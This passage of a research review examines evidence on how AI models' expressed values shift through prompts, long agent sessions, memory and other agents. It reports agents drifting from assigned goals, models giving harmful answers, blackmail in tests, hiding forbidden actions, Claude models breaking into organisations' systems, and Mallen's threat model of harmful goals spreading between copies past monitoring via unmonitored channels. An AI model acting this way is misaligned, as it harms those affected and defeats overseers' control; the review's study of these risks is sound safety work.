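Zhang and colleagues next asked how a developer should change a value. They tested prompts, reasoning, supervised fine-tuning and DPO on two small tuned models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, and measured how far each method shifted each of the ten values. They count a shift as effective if it exceeds a threshold based on differences between national populations. Their rule assigns each value to the least resource-intensive effective method, starting with prompts, or to further pretraining if no method works.

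Of the 20 combinations of model and value, the rule assigned 13 to prompting, 2 to reasoning, 4 to fine-tuning and 1 to pretraining. Some examples show how it works:

| Model and value | Prompt | Reasoning | SFT | DPO | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, self-direction | 0.292 | 0.628 | 0.632 | 0.427 | Prompting |
| Llama, universalism | 0.240 | 0.366 | 0.390 | 0.268 | Reasoning |
| Llama, power | 0.165 | 0.500 | 0.835 | 0.495 | Fine-tuning |
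| Qwen, power | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.835 | 0.335 | Fine-tuning |
| Qwen, tradition | 0.192 | 0.143 | 0.227 | 0.093 | Pretraining |

The rule assigns each value to the first method that works, even if a later one works better. Supervised fine-tuning had a larger effect than prompting on 8 of the 13 values assigned to prompting, including Llama's self-direction. Even if a prompt can change a value, the value may not have come from a prompt. The rule assigned Qwen's tradition score to pretraining only by elimination, since the experiment did not test whether more pretraining would change it. The assignments therefore don't establish that prompts cause most of a model's values and pretraining causes very few.

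The two models also responded differently to the same methods. Reasoning shifted Llama's scores more than prompting did on nine of the ten values and equally on the tenth, but it did not shift Qwen's scores more than prompting on any value. A ranking of the methods based on one model would have been wrong for the other.

There is some doubt about what the shifts measure. Zhang and colleagues say they divided each shift by the strength of the intervention, such as the number of reasoning tokens or training examples, but shifts as large as 0.5 suggest that the table contains undivided figures. Divided figures could not be compared across interventions, because a change per token and a change per training example are in different units.

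The original table has another column, which appears to hold each model's starting scores. If so, Llama started at 0.250 for stimulation, and supervised fine-tuning shifted this by 1.000. On a scale from 0 to 1, however, an average that starts at 0.250 can move by at most 0.750. The shifts may add up the sizes of changes on individual questions, so that rises and falls don't cancel. In that case, random changes in answers would also count as an effect of the intervention.

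The assignments don't strictly follow the rule either. Zhang and colleagues assign Llama's universalism to reasoning, which shifted it by 0.366, but not its power score, which reasoning shifted by 0.500. Under an exception to the rule, a value is assigned to fine-tuning when training shifts it much more than prompting does. Yet they assign Llama's stimulation to prompting in one table and to fine-tuning in another. They also describe Qwen's power score as easy to change, reporting that a targeted prompt raised it from 0.44 to 0.85, although the table assigns it to fine-tuning.

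Zhang and colleagues then checked the assignments on a separate dataset about safety. In 14 of 20 cases (70%), the assigned method was the effective one that needed the fewest resources. Prompting was that method in 17 cases (85%), so always choosing prompting would have been more accurate than following the framework. Reasoning never was, and its effect on Llama's power score fell from 0.500 to zero. The shifts from DPO match the original table to three decimal places in all 20 cases, which suggests that they were reused rather than measured again.

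The study therefore shows that prompts can substantially change the values two small models express, but not what share of the models' values or incoherence comes from each factor.

### When only the format changes

The situations in Zhang and colleagues' prompts might justify different answers, but the order of the answer options does not. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, varied option order and response format to test whether surveys measure stable cultural values in five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked 180 opinion questions with the options in ascending or descending order, and had the models answer either with a number or with the full text of an option.

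On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of the differences between countries in the human data. A researcher could therefore mistake an effect of format for a cultural difference. Khan and colleagues set the temperature to zero and averaged three runs, so random sampling can't explain much of these shifts.

As with the yes-no bias, some of this incoherence may not lie in the model's values. Suppose a model scores 0.70 on a question when the options are in one order and 0.50 when they are reversed. If its answer is a stable leaning plus a fixed preference for the earlier options, then

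leaning = (0.70 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.60 and order effect = (0.70 − 0.50) / 2 = 0.10.

Averaging the model's answers across the two orders would recover its leaning if it had one and the order effect were the same for every question. Otherwise, the average would only look like a stable value. To test this, a researcher could check whether the estimated leaning predicts the model's answers in a third format.

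A second experiment varied the format and the reasoning on the same material. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters into pairs with the same content but contrasting cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist. The models then rated the letters in 600 pairs, covering six cultural dimensions. Requiring a rationale before the rating significantly changed the results on three dimensions. The effect was largest for long-term versus short-term orientation, at 0.770, and almost absent for attitudes to hierarchy, at 0.015.

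Rating the letters separately instead of comparing them also changed the results on three dimensions. Changing the number of points on the rating scale had small effects on five, between 0.031 and 0.088. Telling the model to act as a hiring manager, job applicant or career coach had effects of up to 0.367. Khan and colleagues regard the change of role as trivial, although a coach and a manager might reasonably look for different things in a letter. They measured the effects of role and scale with a different formula from the one they used for reasoning, so we can't tell from these figures whether reasoning matters more than role.

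Prompts can also change a model's answers without giving it the intended values. When Khan and colleagues asked models to answer as people from 15 countries would, the models' answers differed from the human answers, on average, 6.14 times as much as people's answers differed between countries. An automated search for better prompts reduced this ratio to 1.94. In *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, Tang, Pan and colleagues tested six types of prompt designed to change models' value rankings, and also conclude that the rankings are not stable.

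Using forced-choice questions, Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues had the model compare lives in 11 countries on two scales, one with a neutral option and one without. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others when it had no neutral option, but chose "no preference" in every comparison when it had one.

They conclude that expressed preferences are largely constructed in response to the question. Their result more firmly supports the narrower conclusion that a forced choice can make indifference look like a ranking. GPT-4o's two sets of answers therefore need not conflict. But the neutral answers don't prove that the model values all lives equally. Training may have taught it to avoid comparing nationalities without removing a bias that still affects its forced choices.

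Varying the number of lives would help separate these explanations. Mazeika and colleagues did this to estimate how many lives in one country the model would trade for lives in another, whereas Khan and colleagues averaged ratings of countries. Suppose a model could save ten people in one country, save twenty in another, or answer "no preference". If it valued every life equally, it should save the twenty, whichever country they were in. If it chose "no preference" instead, it would be declining to compare the lives, and its neutral answers would reveal little about how it valued them.

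## Long sessions, groups of agents and deployed systems

A long session can change the values a model expresses even though its weights stay fixed, because its input keeps growing. The user's messages, the model's replies and the results from its tools stay in the context, the text the model processes before each new answer. Some systems also save notes in memory files for later sessions or pass one model's output to another. If developers continued training a model after release, any new value could come partly from changed weights.

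### Goals that slip during a long task

Most controlled studies of long sessions concern agents, models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart over time from the goal in its instructions. They had four models manage a fictional investment firm's portfolio. The system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, set the agent's goal as either maximizing profit or minimizing emissions. The agent then received news articles and emails that pressured it to pursue the other goal but contained no direct order to switch.

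The drift score measures how far the share of the budget that an agent invests in line with its goal falls under pressure. An agent that invests 80% this way without pressure and 60% under pressure scores 0.20. When the prompt only stated the goal, agents told to maximize profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimize emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling agents to pursue only the assigned goal and ignore the other removed most of the drift.

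An agent can abandon an assigned goal without changing its values. The messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers deliberately train models to value. An agent that gives up some profit after reading about environmental damage may be acting on a concern it already had. Arike and colleagues could not tell whether the models drifted more away from profit because of their preferences or because the two sets of messages differed.

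In a harder version, the agent first pursued profit as a temporary step towards reducing emissions, then had to recognize when to switch back. Longer first phases led to more drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's investment decisions showed no drift in 240 runs, some with first phases of more than 90,000 tokens.

To find the cause, the researchers replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Most drift scores fell sharply, so distance from the original instructions explains little of the drift. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of replaced replies. They concluded that agents copy patterns from their context, though they call this evidence only suggestive. However, an agent that copied the random strings could not buy stocks, so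 it would get the maximum drift score even without a competing goal.

### Drift inherited from another agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading test on newer models. They measured drift at each step as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M)/T,

where S is the money in stocks that fit the goal, M is the money in stocks that conflict with it, and T is the total budget. With 80% in suitable stocks and 20% in unsuitable ones, the score is 0.20. An agent that invested nothing would score 0.50, so even a fairly high score doesn't always mean that the agent is pursuing the other goal.

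Every model except the older GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift over 30 steps under pressure. The researchers then gave the newer models the record of a GPT-4o mini run that had already drifted and had them continue it for 10 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Models with reasoning resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini did so consistently. This drift is incoherence that depends on the context, because the goal was still in the instructions and another agent's mistakes are no reason to abandon it.

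In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then changed the goal in the system prompt to minimizing emissions but left the rest of the history unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal without reasoning, but usually adopted it with reasoning. When the models instead took over a run in which the goal had switched after 16 steps, reasoning appeared to help Gemini 2.5 Flash but not Sonnet 4.5.

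Some of the drift came from models failing to undo earlier choices. After a longer first phase, several models invested new money correctly but did not sell the unsuitable stocks they already held. Menon and colleagues counted this as drift because the prompt told the agents to use the whole budget, including existing holdings. When they removed that requirement, GPT-5 mini also began to drift in the takeover test, which suggests that unclear instructions cause some of the measured drift.

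The same models recovered better in a simulated emergency room, where the system prompt told them to put insured patients first and other messages urged them to put the sickest first. "Drift" here meant putting the sickest first, so a high drift score could reflect better values than the instructions did.

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) also suggests that trained values affect drift. Its coding agents were pressured to break a constraint in their system prompt, and they drifted more readily in one direction than the other. The paper identifies three possible factors: how well the constraint fits the model's values, the pressure against it and the accumulated context. Training shapes the first factor, and the other two arise in use.

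### Moving away from the Assistant

A model's character can also change during a conversation even if nobody gives it a competing goal. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, averaged its activations across them, and subtracted that average from its average activations when answering as itself. The difference is the direction that Marks and colleagues cited as separating the Assistant from other characters.

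Other language models then played users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant character when helping with coding and writing, but moved much further from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

The user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the model's position, so what looks like gradual drift may be mainly a reaction to what the user had just said. Earlier messages could still matter indirectly, because they influence what the user says next.

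The movement could also be reversed. In one conversation, Qwen accepted the role of an information broker engaged in insider trading and gave unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its activations returned to the Assistant range. It then refused a request about getting a fake passport in half of the reruns, although it had consistently complied with earlier harmful requests.

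Moving away from the Assistant made models more likely to give harmful answers. Across the three models, the correlation between position on the axis and the rate of harmful answers on the next turn was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for only about 15 to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis measures how far a model has moved from its trained character, but it is a poor guide to which values the model now expresses.

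To test whether the movement causes harmful behaviour, Lu and colleagues kept the activations from going below a minimum on the axis:

new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0).

Here h is the activations, v is the Assistant direction and τ is the minimum position along it. For example, if v has length one and the model's position h·v is 3 when τ is 5, the formula adds 2v and raises the position to 5. Positions above 5 stay the same. In two of the models, enforcing this minimum cut harmful answers to role-playing prompts by nearly 60% without reducing performance on tests of ability. It also stopped Qwen from encouraging a simulated user's delusions when the researchers replayed a conversation. This is good evidence that the movement contributes to harmful behaviour, although the models were not using reasoning.

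Much longer sessions of ordinary coding work may also move models away from the Assistant. *ContextEcho* (2026) uses 57 real coding sessions, some of them hundreds or thousands of turns long. It copies a session at several points and asks the model 25 questions about topics such as its identity and preferences. Even frontier models could depart from their usual assistant manner, though this is only indirect evidence of a change in values.

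### Memory that outlasts a session

Changes in context normally disappear when a session ends, but memory files can carry their effects into the next one. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compares the same tasks with no memory, neutral memory and biased memory, running each five times. Biased memories led every model tested to choose worse settings for its tools, even when they were a small share of the memories retrieved. The comparison with neutral memory helps separate the effect of biased content from the effect of having more text in the context.

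An agent's memory can also become biased unintentionally. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarizing can change the recorded strength of a preference. For example, a note that a user "usually likes trains" might become "likes trains" and later "insists on trains". An agent that then refused to book a flight would still be trying to serve the user, but relying on a false record of what the user wants.

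*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) finds that agents can become less reliable across sessions as their memory changes, even when their weights are frozen. Testing the model without its memory would miss this. Researchers could separately test whether memory changes also affect a model's values by restoring an earlier copy of the memory and repeating the same choices.

### Values passed between agents

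When agents work together, one agent's answer becomes part of another's input. Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, measured how values spread this way. They wrote ten yes-or-no questions for each of 56 values and had a language model score the answers from 0 to 10, with higher scores for stronger support. An agent answered the questions after reading answers from five other agents, some of which the researchers had prompted to take an extreme position. They then fitted the line

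y = βx + c,

where x is the average score of the answers the agent read, y is the score of its own answer and c is a constant. If β is 0.6, raising the average by 2 points raises the agent's own score by 1.2.

The average β across the 56 values was 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B, 0.56 for Qwen3 8B, 0.45 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.41 for GPT-4o and 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B. The weights therefore affect how strongly a model responds to its peers. Qwen3 8B averaged only 0.45 on values about the welfare of others. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that prompts hardly changed universalism and benevolence.

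Liu and colleagues next arranged agents in layers, so that each layer read the answers from the one before. They tested three values, with β of 0.98, 0.59 and 0.28. If each layer multiplied a change by β, then 94%, 21% and 2% of the change would remain after three layers. The results broadly followed this pattern, as the change persisted for the value with the highest β and faded quickly for the one with the lowest. A change also spread further when it began with an agent whose answers reached many others.

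But the agents may have been deferring to the group. In a more realistic test, the researchers told only the first agent in a writing team to express a particular value. That value passed almost unchanged through the agents that wrote and revised the text, but they could have been following the first agent's plan without adopting its values. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the values the models expressed, not what the models represent internally.

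Without the other agents' messages, such a change would last only if something stored it or kept passing it on.

### A rare motive that spreads after release

In Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, Alex Mallen argues that a harmful motive could spread between copies of a model during deployment even if it rarely arose. A model might start with mostly benign motives and adopt a harmful goal only in an unusual situation, such as an especially ambitious real-world task. He also speculates that value reflection could produce such goals in more capable models. Other copies could then pick up the goal from shared text or stored memory, or through tampering with the systems that run them. An instance with an ambitious long-term goal would have a reason to spread it so that more copies could work towards it.

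Tests before release could easily miss a motive this rare. If it arises in one of every 100,000 sessions, a test of 10,000 sessions would have about a 90% chance of missing it, while ten million sessions after release would produce about 100 cases. The test would be even more likely to miss the motive if it never included the situation that triggers it.

Mallen considers this the most plausible near-term route to what he calls "consistent adversarial misalignment", in which a model works against its developers across many situations. The main alternative is deceptive alignment, in which a model has a harmful goal during training and hides it. That model would have to hide its goal in most of its developers' tests, whereas a model that had not yet adopted the goal would have nothing to hide. Mallen still thinks this outcome is quite unlikely with current systems because they are not reliable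 or stealthy enough and do not plan well enough over the long term.

The controlled studies support only part of his argument. Some models continued another agent's drift, and others shifted their answers towards those of their peers. But none of these experiments showed a model forming an ambitious goal of its own and spreading it, and GPT-5.1 consistently resisted inherited drift in the trading test. It is also uncertain whether such a goal could survive repeated copying, since many changes faded as they passed between agents.

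### What Anthropic's risk report concluded

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assesses this danger for Claude Mythos Preview. It accepts that an unusual situation could trigger misaligned behaviour and that the model might try to pass its goals to other sessions. But it argues that automated systems or employees monitor most of the text in the available channels, such as code and internal messages. If a large amount of unusual text reached hundreds of instances over a few days, at least one person would probably notice. Early attempts to spread a goal would also probably fail or produce behaviour that was easy to detect.

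Some risk would remain if models used text that people could not interpret or found unmonitored channels. Anthropic considered this risk low, partly because Mythos Preview did not seem to write its reasoning in a coded form during training. Anthropic also thought the model lacked the care and strategic skill to get around the company's safeguards, and had released it to only a few outside customers.

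The report says that tests before release can't cover every situation, so Anthropic also examined data from real internal use. Its monitoring found dishonesty about certain forbidden actions, or attempts to hide them, in fewer than two completions per million. Monitoring can therefore catch some very rare behaviour, but this result doesn't show how much it misses.

Mallen largely agrees with Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos Preview. But he objects that the overall risk assessment leaves out the possibility of spread and seems to assume that the model's motives will stay the same throughout deployment. He also expects the argument from limited skill to fail soon as models improve. Past deployments without spread would offer some reassurance, but less as models become more capable. In another post about the report, Redwood Research argues that current assessments are not yet critical because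 Mythos-level models seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

When Mallen wrote, he found no explicit discussion of this danger in the reports he checked from Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI and Meta. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on another risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026, lists a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. This case weakens an argument that relies on monitoring, though it does not show that any goal spread.

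### The Grok episode

Mallen's main real-world example is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" on X in July 2025. He describes this as a character trait that spread during deployment, partly through the internet. Grok could read posts on X, so its later input could include its own earlier replies and users' reactions to them.

xAI gave a different explanation in its public apology. The company blamed an update to the code that supplied Grok's instructions, which was active for 16 hours, and said the underlying model was not the cause. The instructions told Grok not to worry about offending people who were politically correct and to reflect the tone of the posts it answered. xAI said this made Grok susceptible to extremist views in users' posts.

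If this is right, the new instructions started the episode, and the posts that Grok read may have made it worse. Grok need not have formed a lasting goal or tried to pass one on. Mallen could still be right that the name "MechaHitler" spread from one reply to the next. xAI could have tested this by giving Grok the faulty instructions and the same posts with every mention of the name removed. If Grok had used the name just as often, spread between posts would explain little, but if it had rarely done so, the mentions in those posts would have played an important part.

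Training probably mattered too, because Grok's weights determined how it responded to those instructions. A different model might have ignored them or copied the tone of the posts without adopting the name. xAI's statement that the underlying model was not the cause explains what changed that week, but not why Grok was so vulnerable to the change.

### A new value or an old one

A record of deployment rarely shows whether a model formed a new value or a new situation triggered one it already had from training, because in both cases the model behaves well for a long time and then badly. Anthropic's risk report attributes the blackmail seen in tests of Claude models to behaviour they learned in pretraining, which later training did not sufficiently suppress. Someone who saw only the session could easily conclude that the threat of shutdown had given the model a new desire to survive.

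Later incidents show how hard it is to find the cause, even with access to the training process. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during misconfigured security tests. Anthropic looked for a cause of the biased reasoning that Claude Mythos 5 showed in one of these incidents, but found no single source in the model's training. Such reasoning had become less common across Anthropic's production models, probably because of changes to training. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Mallen's argument implies that tests will miss such behaviour, but they could also have missed a tendency that was present all along.

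Researchers could learn more by resampling a session from just before the behaviour changed, removing the suspected trigger from some copies and the model's earlier reasoning from others. They could also present the trigger at the start of a new session. If the model misbehaved immediately, it would not have needed a long session to develop the tendency. If it misbehaved only after writing a particular line of reasoning, the session would have contributed to the change. Repeating the session with earlier checkpoints would then help show what training contributed.
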